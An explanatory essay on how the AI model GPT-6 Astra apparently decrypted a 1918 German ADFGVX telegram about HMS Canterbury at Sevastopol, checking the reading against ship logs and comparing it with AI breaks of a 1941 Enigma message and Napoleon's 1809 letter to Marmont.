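| T | R | U | P | P | E | N | V | E | R | S | C | H | I | E | B | U | N | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 | 17 | 11 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 19 | 4 | 14 | 15 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 18 | 10 | 6 |

A clerk could memorise such a key, unlike the random-looking squares on Lasry's list. This also made the cipher weaker, because anyone who recovered the column order and recognised the word behind it could work out the square from that word. No known document explains why the Germans accepted this weakness. A retreating army may have found one word easier to pass on than a table of 36 characters, but that is speculation.

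Long everyday words were not unusual as German keys. In his report of about December 1918, Childs prints the thirty keys of a different cipher, nicknamed "Wilhelm", which the radio station at Nauen near Berlin used for years to send numbered messages. The keys include MARIONETTENSPIELER ("puppeteer"), FAHRTUNTERBRECHUNG ("break in a journey") and ESSCHMECKTMIR ("it tastes good to me").

The codebreakers had worked out these words themselves. At first they knew only the order in which each key used the cipher's 22 alphabets, so they gave each alphabet an arbitrary letter. G occurred in all thirty keys, so they took it for E. N was always followed by F or A, which suggested the German combinations CH and CK. They then filled in the rest. Childs and his colleagues were therefore used to looking for a German word behind a key, which may be why his book gives TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG as a word, while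 Lasry's list gives only strings of numbers.

### The arithmetic for the first letter

The message's 170 symbols fill eight complete rows under a 19-letter key, plus 18 cells of a ninth row. The last cell of that row, under the final G of the key, is empty, so that column has eight symbols and the other 18 columns have nine.

The ciphertext goes under the key column by column, and the arithmetic in prinz's post follows that order. But the post describes the encrypted message as standing under the key "in rows of 19", which could mislead a beginner into copying it in row by row, from left to right, and getting nonsense.

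To find the first letter of the plaintext, one needs the symbols at the top of the first two columns, T and R. T ranks 16th, so 15 columns come before it in the ciphertext, and one of them is the short G column:

14 × 9 + 1 × 8 = 134

The T column starts with the next symbol, number 135, which is A. R ranks 13th, so 12 columns come before it, again including G:

11 × 9 + 1 × 8 = 107

The R column starts with symbol 108, which is V. Paired with A, it makes AV, which stands for E, the first letter of EIN ("a" or "an").

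AV also happens to stand for E in the HOUSE square that prinz uses to introduce the cipher. Either square would give the same first letter, so this step illustrates the procedure but is hardly evidence for the key. The post ends there, with 84 characters left and the remark that one repeats the process for the rest of the message.

### The German text, word by word

The first half of the plaintext, about the cruiser, is:

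EIN ENGLISCHER KREUZER EINLIEG X SEWASTOPOL X S4STEN X

The second half is about the squadron:

EIN GESCHWADER DER X ALLIIERTEN FOLGT 26STEN X

A decrypted ADFGVX message has no spaces, so either the model or prinz added them. Otherwise the text seems to be exactly what the key produces. It has 85 characters, counting the digits and every X, and the cipher uses two symbols for each character, which makes 170 symbols. Nobody has dropped or added letters to make the German smoother, and its two mistakes remain.

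German clerks used the letter X as a separator, either for a full stop or simply for a break, and encrypted it like any other letter. Childs prints a July 1918 message from General Erich Ludendorff, sent in another cipher, that contains the string GRXEICHHORNX. Childs reads the first X as the full stop in the abbreviation "GR." (for *Gruppe*, "group") and leaves out the second, which only marks the end of the name Eichhorn. The Xs around SEWASTOPOL also set off a name.

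The X between DER ("of the") and ALLIIERTEN ("Allies") interrupts a phrase, which looks odd at first. Another message in the same collection, a request for 4,000 pairs of boots, has a similar X in its ending, NACH X ODERBERG ("to Oderberg"). The double I in ALLIIERTEN is correct German spelling.

EINLIEG is not a German word. prinz translates it as "arrived", which fits EINLIEF, from *einlaufen*, "to put into port". An ordinary sentence would split the verb into *lief* and *ein*, but German telegrams often kept the two parts together and left out small words such as "in". EINLIEF is a better guess than EINLIEGT, which one could get by reading the X that follows as a garbled T. *Liegt* ("lies") can describe a ship in port, but *einliegen* is used for something enclosed with a letter. The cruiser is at Sevastopol in both readings.

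prinz leaves the first digit of S4STEN open, but if the rest of the word is sound, German grammar allows only one date. The 4th and the 14th would be 4TEN and 14TEN. From the 20th onwards the ending is -STEN, as in 26STEN at the end of this message, or in ACHTUNDZWANZIGSTEN ("twenty-eighth") in another message that Childs prints. The only day of the month that ends in 4 and takes -STEN is the 24th. The log of HMS Canterbury has the same day, but one can get there without it.

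FOLGT ("follows") is also a little strange, because it is in the present tense although the message went out on 27 November, a day after the squadron was due. Somebody may have drafted the text a day or two before it was sent, or the writer may not have cared much about tenses. prinz does not comment on this. The cruiser's name does not appear in the message either, so the identification with Canterbury depends entirely on the log.

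Two wrong letters out of 85 is a low count for this collection and suggests that no symbols were missing from the message. Unlike most of the leftover messages that readers solved in 2017, this one could apparently be decrypted with the right key without repair.

### Which book is which

prinz gives page 217 for the message and pages 214 to 215 for the key, which sounds like two places a few pages apart in one book. They are in two different books, and a third text by Childs has a title very like one of them:

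| Text by Childs | What it is | Pages that matter here |
|---|---|---|
| *General Solution of the ADFGVX Cipher System* | The volume of 2000 with the intercepted messages | 217, for the ciphertext |
| *The History and Principles of German Military Ciphers, 1914–1918* | An account of German ciphers during the war | 214–215, for the key |
| *German Military Ciphers from February to November 1918* | A brief survey from about December 1918 | None cited |

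prinz names the *History and Principles* in connection with the key but gives no title for page 217. The order of the messages settles the matter. *General Solution* prints them by date of interception, and the message of 22 November about an Allied fleet and Kerch is on page 215. A message of 27 November belongs just after it. Anyone who looks for the key on page 215 of this volume will find the Kerch message instead.

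The third text has probably caused one mistake already. Семеренко, in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, says the key is in a book on German military ciphers published in 1935. That date fits the survey, which the War Department printed with a foreword dated June 1934 and, on some pages, a printer's number containing 35. But the survey is unlikely to contain this key, because it covers the months up to November 1918 and Childs dates the key's first use to December.

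### A December key on a November message

The model's hypothesis is that the printed starting date of 9 December kept later codebreakers from trying the key. This does not explain why a German clerk used the key twelve days early, on 27 November, and prinz writes that the reason is unknown.

The Germans may have been using the key for some time before 9 December. Семеренко writes that it was "officially" introduced that day, but prinz mentions no German order, only that the key was in use from then on. Childs was on the Allied side. Lasry and colleagues describe how the British and Americans had to recover the keys by hand from intercepted messages, so Childs presumably dated a key by the messages his section could read with it. In that case, 9 December is the date of the earliest message his section connected with this key. The record for these weeks is also thin, and Lasry's list has no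 key for 2 to 6 December.

The date is less open to doubt. The message appears two pages after one from 22 November, in a book that lists messages in the order they were intercepted, and its contents fit late November.

Similar irregularities occur elsewhere in the same traffic. The closest case is Berlin's order of 13 November to monitor Russian and Polish army radio. If Norbert was right that a clerk had encrypted it with the western key, then even clerks in Berlin had more than one key and could pick the wrong one. A clerk at a Black Sea station could easily have made the same mistake two weeks later.

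This comparison has two weak points. Nobody in the 2017 discussion checked the new key against a second western message, so its western origin is still Norbert's inference, though a good one. Also, a western key for 13 November was valid somewhere on that day, whereas TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG, if Childs's date is right, was not yet valid anywhere on 27 November. To use it, the clerk would have needed a list of future keys and would have had to skip ahead about four key periods. It is unclear how far in advance the stations received their keys.

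The Germans also reused the key for 16–18 November after nearly three weeks. TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG could likewise have been used earlier in November, with Childs recording only the later period. However, 27 November already had a regular key, so the two would have been in use at the same time. That is possible, because two keys also share the dates 13–15 November, but the smaller group there still has 13 messages. A single message is not enough to tell a second regular key from a clerk's mistake.

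The message with two dates, on page 73 of *General Solution*, suggests a different explanation, an Allied clerical error. Its dates are thirteen days apart, almost the same gap as between the Sevastopol message and its key, so somebody on the Allied side may well have misdated the key too. But the key's date is in a different book, so the double date is only weak evidence of this.

The explanation that requires the fewest assumptions is that the starting date is too late. It requires only that the Allies noticed the key some time after the Germans began using it, not that a clerk was careless or that a key list was issued weeks ahead. The clerk's mistake comes second, mainly because of the order of 13 November. A German list of keys for November and December 1918 would settle the question, but most of the army's records are gone, so such a list may not survive.

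## Why the reading is right

It is unclear why the Germans used the key early, but this does little to weaken the solution. A wrong key turns an ADFGVX message into gibberish, whereas this one produced two German statements about events that really happened. The match with the log of HMS Canterbury, which much of the press presented as the proof, adds support, but the German text would be convincing without it.

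### How much text is enough

Suppose the passer-by at the garden gate finds a note with only the word GSPH. Key one turns it into FROG, and key four turns it into COLD. Both are English words, so the passer-by cannot tell which one the neighbour meant. NFFU BU OPPO is long enough that only one of the 25 possible keys turns it into English.

The *unicity distance* of a cipher is the length at which this ambiguity usually disappears and only one sensible reading is likely to remain. The American mathematician Claude Shannon introduced the idea in 1949. A rough formula is:

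unicity distance ≈ log₂(number of keys) ÷ redundancy per character

The base-2 logarithm of the number of possible keys is the information needed to pick out one key, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Redundancy* is the part of a text that a reader could have guessed. A random character from the 36 in the square carries about 5.2 bits. A letter of ordinary German carries perhaps 1.5 bits, because a reader can often guess it from the letters before it. After a C, for instance, the next letter is usually H or K. A telegram is harder to guess than a novel, so 2.2 bits per character is a safer estimate here, which leaves a redundancy of 3 bits per character.

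ADFGVX has about 10⁶⁴ possible keys, or 213 bits, so its unicity distance is about 71 characters. The message has 85. A codebreaker who could try every key would therefore probably find only one that gives readable German. The margin is small, though. The 71-character figure assumes a redundancy of 3 bits per character, and with 2.5 bits the unicity distance would be about 85 characters, the length of the message.

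But GPT-6 Astra used one German word for both the square and the columns, so it did not pick its key from all 10⁶⁴ possible keys. prinz doesn't say how many words the model tried, but suppose it was a million, more than most dictionaries contain. A million keys correspond to only 20 bits, which reduces the unicity distance to about seven characters. The first seven characters of the plaintext are EINENGL, the beginning of "an English", and another 78 follow.

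By the same estimate, the chance that any one wrong key turns these 170 symbols into readable German is about one in 10⁷⁷. The exponent is rough, because the redundancy figure is a guess and the output of a wrong key is not perfectly random. But even if the true exponent were half as large, the chance would still be far too small to matter.

Readers who distrust such estimates can look at the single word SEWASTOPOL. Ten characters drawn at random from the square would spell it about once in 3.7 × 10¹⁵ attempts. A text of 85 characters has 76 places where the word could start, so the chance of finding it anywhere in a random text is about one in 48 trillion. The word also fits its context, since a cruiser has just arrived there.

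The two wrong letters hardly weaken the argument, since German messages often contain such errors even when the solution is undisputed. *Modern Cryptanalysis of the Truppenschlüssel* (2021), a paper on a German hand cipher of the Second World War, examines two radio messages of 17 September 1941 for which sheets with both the ciphertext and the plaintext survive. The plaintext pair SQ became FF in one message and BF in the other, although the cipher allows only one of these, and the researchers had to correct such errors before they could reconstruct the key.

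### A result anyone can repeat

Language models sometimes invent things, but a check would show if GPT-6 Astra had made up the German. Under a given key, each of the 85 characters follows from two particular symbols of the ciphertext, so the solver chooses only where to put the spaces and how to interpret the two wrong letters. Max Baertl had much more choice with the message of 22 November about Kerch, because he had to complete it from fragments. Proposed solutions of the Voynich manuscript usually allow even more choice, so two people applying the same method to the same page could get different texts.

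The key's origin also supports the reading. Someone free to design a key could fill the square so that a ciphertext yielded a few words of their choice. Childs died in 1987, so he cannot have tailored TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG to a reading that appeared in 2026. Even if prinz had cited the wrong pages of Childs's book, the argument would still hold, because an ordinary military word that controls both steps leaves almost no room for tailoring.

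Everything needed to check the reading is public. A reader can decrypt the ciphertext with the key, or encrypt the German text and compare the resulting 170 symbols with the printed ones. *World War I Coded Message Appears Cracked, Finally* (Williams, 2026), on the electronics site Hackaday, refers readers who want to experiment with the cipher to dCode, a website that carries out the steps automatically, so most of the work is typing in the symbols. If the German were invented, the two sets of symbols would disagree almost everywhere, and anyone could quickly publish the evidence.

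Nobody seems to have posted such evidence. Its absence counts for only a little, because there is no sign that many people have tried. Reports appeared in at least seven countries, but they seem to rest on prinz's post or on one another, and none describes a new decryption. The first comment under the post congratulates prinz. Williams, more careful than most, writes "If this decoding is correct".

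Lasry, who has software for exactly this cipher, and Schmeh, whose list prompted the work, are best placed to comment, but neither appears to have said anything in public about the solution. Weierud's confirmation concerns the Enigma message that GPT-6 Astra broke. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, called the Enigma result "pretty amazing" but did not discuss the 1918 message.

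### The Black Sea in November 1918

German troops had occupied Sevastopol in May 1918, after Russia left the war. Allied warships could not reach them there because Germany's ally, the Ottoman Empire, controlled the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. The armistice of Mudros, which Ottoman and British representatives signed on 30 October, opened the straits to the Allies.

The Compiègne armistice of 11 November required the Germans to leave the Black Sea ports and hand over the Russian warships they had seized there. Their troops in the former Russian Empire also had to go home, but only once the Allies thought the time was right. So in late November, German soldiers and radio stations were still in Crimea and southern Ukraine, and the Allied ships heading there were no longer coming to fight.

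One of these ships was HMS Canterbury, a light cruiser of 3,750 tons with a crew of 368. It had fought at Jutland in 1916 and spent most of the war at Harwich, on the east coast of England. It left there on 24 October 1918 and reached Mudros on 2 November. Ten days later it followed Agamemnon through the Dardanelles, and on the morning of 13 November it anchored off Constantinople. Its log then has these entries, among others:

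| Date | What the crew recorded |
|---|---|
| 23 November | 1.05 pm: left Constantinople and went up the Bosphorus |
| 24 November | 6.00 am: sighted land; 10.20 am: moored to two buoys in Sevastopol harbour |
| 25 November | 11.00 am: landed parties to take charge of German ships, namely the battleship Wolia, submarines and the yacht Loreley |
| 26 November | 11.30 am: "Allied Squadron arrived" |
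| 27 November | Cleaning, prayers, physical drill and training classes |
| 8 December | Left Sevastopol in the late afternoon |
| 9 December | Stopped off Odessa in the morning and anchored near Nikolaiev in the afternoon |

The Wolia was a Russian battleship in German hands, so it was exactly the kind of ship the armistice required Germany to give up.

A second document shows that the Allies had planned this timetable. The Australian War Memorial's *Papers of Cyril John Percy Hill* include a copy of the orders that Vice Admiral Calthorpe, the British commander-in-chief, issued on 24 November for the voyage to Sevastopol. According to these orders, Canterbury had already left on the 23rd with HMS Northesk and the French destroyer Bisson. The main force would leave Constantinople on the 25th. It consisted of five battleships (two British, two French and one Italian), two cruisers and nine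 destroyers, two of them Greek. The depot ship HMS Adamant and the submarine E.21 would join it off the Crimean coast at 7 a.m. Greenwich time on 26 November.

Before the others came, Canterbury's crew also had orders from Calthorpe to mark the mooring buoys for the Allied battleships with their national flags and, if possible, arrange berths for the smaller ships.

### What the ship's log adds

Родина writes that the message matches the log completely. This goes a little too far, because the first digit of the cruiser's date is missing. Anyone who uses the log to fill in the 2 can't also count the 24th as a successful prediction.

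The ending -STEN reduces this problem because it already points to the 24th. The other possible dates also make poor sense in November 1918. On the 4th, Canterbury was still at Mudros and the Allied fleet had not yet passed the Dardanelles. The 14th was only the day after the fleet reached Constantinople. So the log gives some support to the 24th, as long as one has first worked out the date from the German.

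The 26th is a cleaner test because both digits are legible, and the log records the squadron's arrival on that day. Calthorpe's orders point to the same date, although they show only what he intended. The National Maritime Museum's *Personal log kept as gunnery officer on HMS TEMERAIRE* may provide a third record. It covers October 1918 to April 1919, and Temeraire was one of the two British battleships in the squadron. An entry for 26 November would confirm the arrival from aboard one of the ships.

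The log is better evidence for the 26 than anything in the cipher. A reader can spot a wrong letter in KREUZER at once, but a date with a wrong digit often still looks plausible. If the original was 25STEN or 28STEN, garbles could have turned it into 26STEN, and nothing in the grammar would reveal the error. The unicity distance doesn't help, because it applies to the reading as a whole and not to each digit.

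The orders also strengthen the case that the unnamed English cruiser was Canterbury. prinz relies on the log, which shows that Canterbury arrived on the right day but could leave open whether another British cruiser came with it. Calthorpe lists only Canterbury and two destroyers as sailing on the 23rd. Both cruisers in the main force were due to arrive with the battleships two days later.

The log is much weaker evidence that the model didn't invent the text. A transcript of the log is on the open web, so a model that can browse could have read it first and then written a plausible telegram to match. According to prinz, GPT-6 Astra solved the message first and then looked for the log to check its work. This is probably what happened, but outsiders have only prinz's word for it. Anyone who can repeat the decryption can check the text without relying on that account.

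### Could the message date from December?

The message is dated November 1918, but the key's printed starting date is 9 December. The naval record makes it very unlikely that the message was really sent in December and somebody wrote down the wrong month.

Two details count against the possibility that a clerk sent the message after 9 December, describing the events of November. The clerk wrote that the squadron "follows", but by then it had been in port for at least 13 days. The message also gives the dates without a month, and anyone who received it in December would have taken "the 26th" to mean 26 December.

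The other possibility is that the message describes similar events a month later. Canterbury could not have been the cruiser that arrived at Sevastopol on 24 December, because it was at Nikolaiev from 9 December to 10 January. A different English cruiser could have arrived that day, followed by a different squadron on the 26th. But then the same sequence would have to have happened on the same two days of both months, and the December message would have to have ended up by chance among those of late November in Childs's book.

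The log therefore makes the date of the message more certain. In a way, it also makes the date of the key harder to explain, because the simplest explanation would have been a mistake about the month.

### Was it a warning?

Tyson's headline presents the message as a warning, and Tech Times UK calls it a "radio alert". Williams is closer to the text, describing the message as a report about a British ship's movements. Родина asks why anybody would send a warning about something that had already happened, but does not answer the question.

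Part of the answer is that the idea of a warning comes from the press. The German text contains no call for vigilance and no instructions. Its first half describes an arrival that had happened three days before the message was sent, so a warning could not have changed it.

German commanders elsewhere still had good reasons to want the news. Within about a day of Canterbury's arrival, the British landed parties to take over ships in the harbour, and the Allies now had a say in when German troops could go home. An officer at headquarters would have wanted to know how many Allied ships had come and when to expect the rest.

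The "follows" in the second half is harder to explain, since the squadron had arrived the morning before the message went out. The likeliest explanation is still that somebody wrote the text on 24 or 25 November. Calthorpe's orders support this, because they show that the date of the 26th was fixed by the time Canterbury reached Sevastopol. The orders went only to the Allied ships, but Canterbury's crew had to prepare moorings for five battleships in a harbour full of German ships. Calthorpe also expected a vessel from Sevastopol to meet the fleet off the coast. At least one German in the port had very likely learned what was coming, and when.

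The text also doesn't mention that British sailors went to take charge of the Wolia, the submarines and the Loreley at eleven in the morning on 25 November. A German writing after that would have had more important news than the arrival of one cruiser. This is an argument from silence, and another telegram could have reported the loss of the ships, but the omission fits a text from the 24th or early on the 25th.

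No document shows why this message would have taken two or three days, but delays could easily arise in this network. Nikolaiev was its main relay station, so a message could go out more than once on its way to Germany, and stations asked each other to repeat telegrams they had not received properly. Allied listeners may have intercepted a later relay or a repeat.

The writer may also have been somewhere other than Sevastopol. A station passing on second-hand news on the 27th might not have known that the squadron was already in port. This would be another form of delay, and it remains possible because nobody has established who sent the message.

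Another suggestion is that the clerk was listing events in order, the cruiser on the 24th and then the squadron on the 26th, and used the present tense because telegrams often do. This is less likely if EINLIEG stands for EINLIEF, which is the better guess. The clerk would then have used the past tense for the cruiser and the present for the squadron, which suggests that the squadron was still at sea.

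The Allies could also have recorded the interception a day or two late, but there is no evidence that they did, and a slow telegram explains the tense just as well.

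## What the model did and what the people did

Anyone can check the decryption, but only prinz saw how GPT-6 Astra arrived at it. The newsletter post is the only first-hand account, and most of it explains how ADFGVX works. prinz published no prompts, session record or running time, so readers have to infer the model's share of the work from a few sentences. More detailed accounts from two other users, who solved historical ciphers with the same model that month, help with this.

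### Five tasks

The table divides the work on the Sevastopol message into five tasks and shows whom prinz credits with each:

| Task | Credited to GPT-6 Astra | Credited to people | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the message | Nothing | Schmeh's site, for the list | Who picked this message, and whether the model tried others |
| Finding the sources | The ship's log | Childs, for the book with the key | Who found the book |
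| Proposing the key | Using TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG | Nothing beyond Childs's record of it | How many other keys failed |
| Decrypting | The German text | Nothing | Whether the model wrote a program, and who translated the German |
| Checking against history | Canterbury's arrival | Nothing | Whether prinz asked for the check |

Who chose the message affects how to judge the model's success. If prinz picked one message, the model solved the only one it tried, but if prinz gave it the whole group, it may have solved one in twenty. Tech Times UK writes only that the cipher "was selected" from the list, not who selected it. A later newsletter by prinz on RICHI-240 concerns the same group, so the model probably worked on more than one of these messages, but outsiders don't know how often it failed.

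The most important step was probably finding the key, but prinz describes it very briefly. The post links to Lasry's keys as "a list of known keys", but TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG is not among them, so somebody had to find it in a book by Childs. prinz writes only that the model used the word "as described" in the book, which leaves open whether GPT-6 Astra found the book by itself or prinz uploaded it with the message. It seems more likely that the model found it, because the same model went looking for archive files when it worked on an Enigma message. If prinz uploaded the book, the model contributed less, because it only tried a key from pages it had been given.

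It is also unclear how the model got past the printed date. It may have judged that the date could be wrong, or it may have tried every key it could find and noticed the discrepancy only when one worked. The second approach would take less insight but give the same result. According to Tech Times UK's subheading, the model tested "complex keywords", in the plural, but prinz names only one.

The decryption was routine, since a clerk of 1918 could do it with pencil and paper. According to prinz, the model "felt compelled to check its work". The phrase is playful, but it implies that nobody asked for the historical check. Tech Times UK credits prinz with checking the squadron's date, but this is probably a misreading. In the post, the sentence about the squadron continues the one about what the model found, and the squadron's entry is only two days later in the same log.

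The prompts would be more useful than the running time. In July 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published some of its researchers' prompts from a project on modern encryption. Willison (2026), in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, quotes several of them. One researcher complains that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve" and therefore don't try. Others refuse to let the model change its target, or remind it that the result has to be worth publishing. The finished results don't show how much the researchers pushed the model. Likewise, prinz may have typed a single sentence or many.

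Much of the work was also done long before prinz opened the program. An Allied operator took down the message, Childs preserved it and recorded the key, and Schmeh drew attention to the unsolved group. Other people put the log of HMS Canterbury online. GPT-6 Astra brought these pieces together, but it would have had nothing to match without both the operator's work and Childs's.

### Matching a key and breaking a cipher

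Suppose the passer-by at the garden gate finds an old notebook in which somebody has listed the neighbours' keys. According to the notebook, the neighbours began using key four in December. The passer-by tries it on a note from November, and the note turns into English. This is a good find, but it doesn't show whether the passer-by could have read the note without the notebook.

The same applies to GPT-6 Astra. Breaking ADFGVX requires finding one key among about 10⁶⁴, while matching a recorded key requires choosing only among those that somebody has written down. Even if there were fifty recorded keys, trying each on all 38 or so messages that remained unread after 2017 would take about 1,900 decryptions, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The hard part is thinking to try recorded keys and having the book that contains the right one.

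Someone who can break a cipher also has a chance of reading the next message, even if its key is unknown, whereas the key TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG decrypts only messages encrypted with that word. It is unknown whether GPT-6 Astra could have broken the Sevastopol message without the key. Doing so would have been much more remarkable than the success prinz reported, because even Lasry's specialised program would probably have struggled with so short a text.

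None of this makes the plaintext less certain, because a correct key produces the same German whether the solver calculated the key or found it in a library.

The match still seems valuable because it required unusually wide reading. Hardly anyone has both of Childs's books and the log of a British ship at hand. If the model found these sources by itself, finding them was its main achievement.

Persistence is also part of the case, as in TechRadar's *'What AI mostly brings is persistence'*, but there is little evidence of it for the Sevastopol message. The model could have found the key within minutes, since prinz doesn't mention any failed attempts.

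The evidence that the model checked its own work is better, although it also depends on prinz's account. After it had readable German, the model apparently went on to look for an independent record, as a careful historian would, even though language models have a reputation for presenting wrong answers with confidence.

All this was library work that any patient person could have done, but nobody is known to have done it, even though the ciphertext had been in print since 2000. Carter Church, who used GPT-6 Astra on a letter from the Napoleonic Wars, headed part of his account "A problem nobody could afford". The description also fits the Sevastopol message, because few experts would spend a week on a two-sentence telegram with no guarantee that it could be read.

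### The Enigma message of July 1941

Two days before prinz's post, a user wrote to Frode Weierud about a much harder problem, an Enigma message dated 10 July 1941 and labelled MVUEH after its first five letters. The Enigma machine encrypted text with rotating wheels and plug connections, and its key specified how to set them. In the message, the sender reports from a place called Rosenow and asks for his marching route and an immediate answer by radio.

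Weierud and Geoff Sullivan run a project to break surviving German Army messages. As they explain in Crypto Cellar Research's *Breaking German Wehrmacht Ciphers*, they broke their first message in March 2003 and later released some of the unbroken ones as a public challenge. Crypto Cellar Research's *Overview of still unbroken 1941 Messages*, dated 27 July 2026, still listed MVUEH, which has 82 letters of ciphertext, with the note "Fails".

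According to Weierud, the user only asked GPT-6 Astra to see if it could break any of the messages on the website. The model chose MVUEH as the most promising and suspected that its text was related to that of the next message in the log. It then wrote its own Enigma simulator and search software, and found the key after many failed approaches. Weierud confirmed the key and the plaintext.

This was a genuine break, because nobody had a record of the key, but it relied on earlier human work. The plaintext of the next message in the log was known only because Alex Shovkoplyas had broken it in 2017, and the two plaintexts are almost identical. The model also had to cope with several errors in the published copy of the ciphertext, which may have defeated earlier attempts.

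The accounts disagree about how independently the model worked. Weierud writes that it did the job "entirely on its own". IT之家's *开发者借助OpenAI GPT-6 Astra，破译83年前德军无线电密文* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, has a section headed "AI did not complete the break alone". It describes GPT-6 Astra and several specialised agents as the user's tools, and reports that he set the goal and decided what to try next. (The message was 85 years old, not 83 as in the headline.)

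Both sides have some support. IT之家 worked from the user's case study, while Weierud wrote in a comment on Schneier's blog that he doesn't have all the logs. On the other hand, IT之家 gives no example of a decision the user made alone, and the user told people that he had put 99 times more effort into the website about the break than into the break itself. The figure is presumably a joke, but someone who had steered every step probably wouldn't make it. The model probably did nearly all the technical work, but it is unknown how much the user steered it.

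Reports of the running time vary too. IT之家 and Church, who followed the case closely, both give about ten hours, while Weierud mentions what the model achieved "in two days". These figures are compatible if the model worked for about ten hours in total over two days, including its search for archive records. Ten hours is the better figure because it comes from the user's side and refers to the time the model spent on the problem.

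The user's name is Carter Leffen. Weierud's page spells it "Leffer", but this must be a slip, since he writes "Leffen" in his comment on Schneier's blog. IT之家 and the address of the user's X account also have "Leffen". Leffen works for Bloomberg in New York as a product development coach and is not a professional codebreaker.

Even with this much documentation, Weierud could not explain everything the model had done. Its logs contained correct references for two files in the Bundesarchiv, the German federal archives, that do not appear on his website. He had spent several weeks researching those files. He doubted that they were important to the break, but he didn't know where the model had found the references. Outsiders can't raise such questions about the Sevastopol message because prinz has published no logs for it.

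At least one other model can do this kind of work. Weierud added in the same comment that on 20 September somebody had broken another message from the list, dated 31 July 1941, with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

### The letter to Marmont

The third solution is the longest. In March 1809, shortly before Austria went to war with France, Napoleon wanted General Marmont to know where the French and allied armies stood. Marmont was in Dalmatia, across the Adriatic from Italy, and Austrian territory separated him from the other French forces. Napoleon told his stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, to write to Marmont in cipher. The surviving letter has one line of ordinary French, followed by 24 rows of numbers, letters and invented signs. Church (2026), in *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809*, counts 1,300 cipher units and 155 different signs, some standing for letters and others for whole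 words.

Church is an engineer at the security company SentinelOne and had never broken a cipher before. He got the idea from Leffen's post but, unlike Leffen, chose the target himself. He found it on a list kept by Satoshi Tomokiyo, who has spent decades documenting unsolved ciphers. Another solver, Daniel Bourdeau, had attempted the letter but stopped because he could not find the ciphertext, which was online as a small picture in a 1969 French army journal. Church believes Bourdeau was also using AI models. If so, this is one of the few recorded failed attempts that used them.

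According to Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*, Church wrote on X on 30 September that he had given GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image. The model finished about six hours later, having read the signs from the picture, decided which were the same sign in different handwriting, and recovered the French. Church points out that transcription and codebreaking are usually separate skills and often separate careers.

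The phrase "one image" leaves out an important human contribution. Daniel Tant, a French historian of cryptology, had already worked out 33 of the cipher's letter values, and the model started with them. These values cover 435 of the 1,300 units, about a third. ARCSI's *Code entre Eugène de Beauharnais et le Général Grammont*, a table apparently by Tant, also lists common words such as *général* and *vous*, with blank spaces beside them. GPT-6 Astra identified 29 signs for whole words and worked out the remaining letters.

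Church published the key and a script that regenerates the French text, so others can test the solution. He told Live Science that there was "essentially zero chance" that a wrong key would produce coherent and historically consistent text. This argument is convincing for the Marmont letter as a whole, but less so for every word, because the solver has to assign a meaning to each sign separately, and a sign that occurs only once or twice could easily have the wrong one. In the Sevastopol message, one German word determines the reading of all 85 characters.

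Church also tried to rule out that the model had composed the letter from its knowledge of the war. According to IT之家's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra破解拿破仑1809年密信，揭示战前军事部署* (2026), he reran the analysis without the historical texts related to Napoleon and Marmont. This was sensible, but it couldn't remove what the model had learned in training. The script is better protection because it produces the text from the signs and the key alone.

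The three cases compare as follows:

| | Sevastopol message | Enigma message MVUEH | Letter to Marmont |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 November 1918 | 10 July 1941 | March 1809 |
| Length | 170 symbols | 82 letters | About 1,300 units |
| Who chose it | Not stated | GPT-6 Astra | Church |
| Help from earlier human work | The complete key | A solved message with almost the same text | The values of a third of the units |
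| What the model had to find | Which recorded key fits | An unknown key | The meaning of the remaining signs |
| Running time | Not stated | About ten hours | About six hours |
| Published prompts or logs | None | Code and search data; Weierud saw some of the logs | Key and script |

The Sevastopol message is clearly the least impressive of the three as codebreaking, and the least well documented. But the other two make prinz's account easier to believe, because a model that can choose an Enigma message and write the software to break it should have no trouble trying a printed key on an ADFGVX message.

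### What specialists think

Weierud, who has worked on these Enigma messages for more than twenty years, is the most enthusiastic of the specialists. He writes that GPT-6 Astra behaved "like a very professional cryptanalyst and archive researcher", and that a human would have needed weeks or months for the same work. He says he is "still in awe" of the Enigma break.

Schneier seems to think the strength of these systems is in work that people find tedious. In a reader comment under Schneier (2026), *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, Clive Robinson quotes a line, apparently from his post, that AI is "good at things that involve lots of searching and testing". Robinson accepts this but considers it a narrow talent. He thinks such successes come from problems where simple rules can check an answer and a computer can run many tests at once.

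A wrong key to an old cipher produces nonsense, so the failure is obvious at once and the model can try another idea. Most historical questions, such as why the clerk used a December key in November, offer no such check, and the model's hypothesis about earlier solvers was indeed weaker than its decryption.

In comments under the same post, readers raised doubts about the two-line number cipher from a book of 1653 that Anthropic's model Claude Fable had reportedly solved. One reader linked to a page that claims to refute the solution. Another had found an unsourced statement on Wikipedia that the cipher does not appear in the original edition, and noticed that the solvers seemed to have used a reprint of 1834. The readers did not settle the matter, and one asked whether more specialists in historical ciphers would comment. Leffen went to such a specialist about the Enigma message before the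 result became public, but prinz mentions no similar step for the 1653 cipher.

TechRepublic's *Oxford Professor Says WWII's Enigma Code 'Wouldn't Stand a Chance'* quotes Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, who thought that systems like ChatGPT could easily reproduce the logic of the bombe, the British codebreaking machine of the Second World War. GPT-6 Astra did write software of this kind, but specialists had had such software for years and had still not solved MVUEH, because its key was unusual and its transcription faulty.

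Others had seen AI fail at much simpler tasks. In February 2026, Tomokiyo presented a puzzle from a Japanese television series on his blog, Cryptiana (2026). The solver had to factor a large number into primes and turn the exponents into letters. Tomokiyo found it interesting that AI failed at this, but he didn't name the system. Seven months later, his site was directing solvers to Bourdeau, who by Church's count had fully or partly read more than thirty ciphers from such lists within a few weeks.

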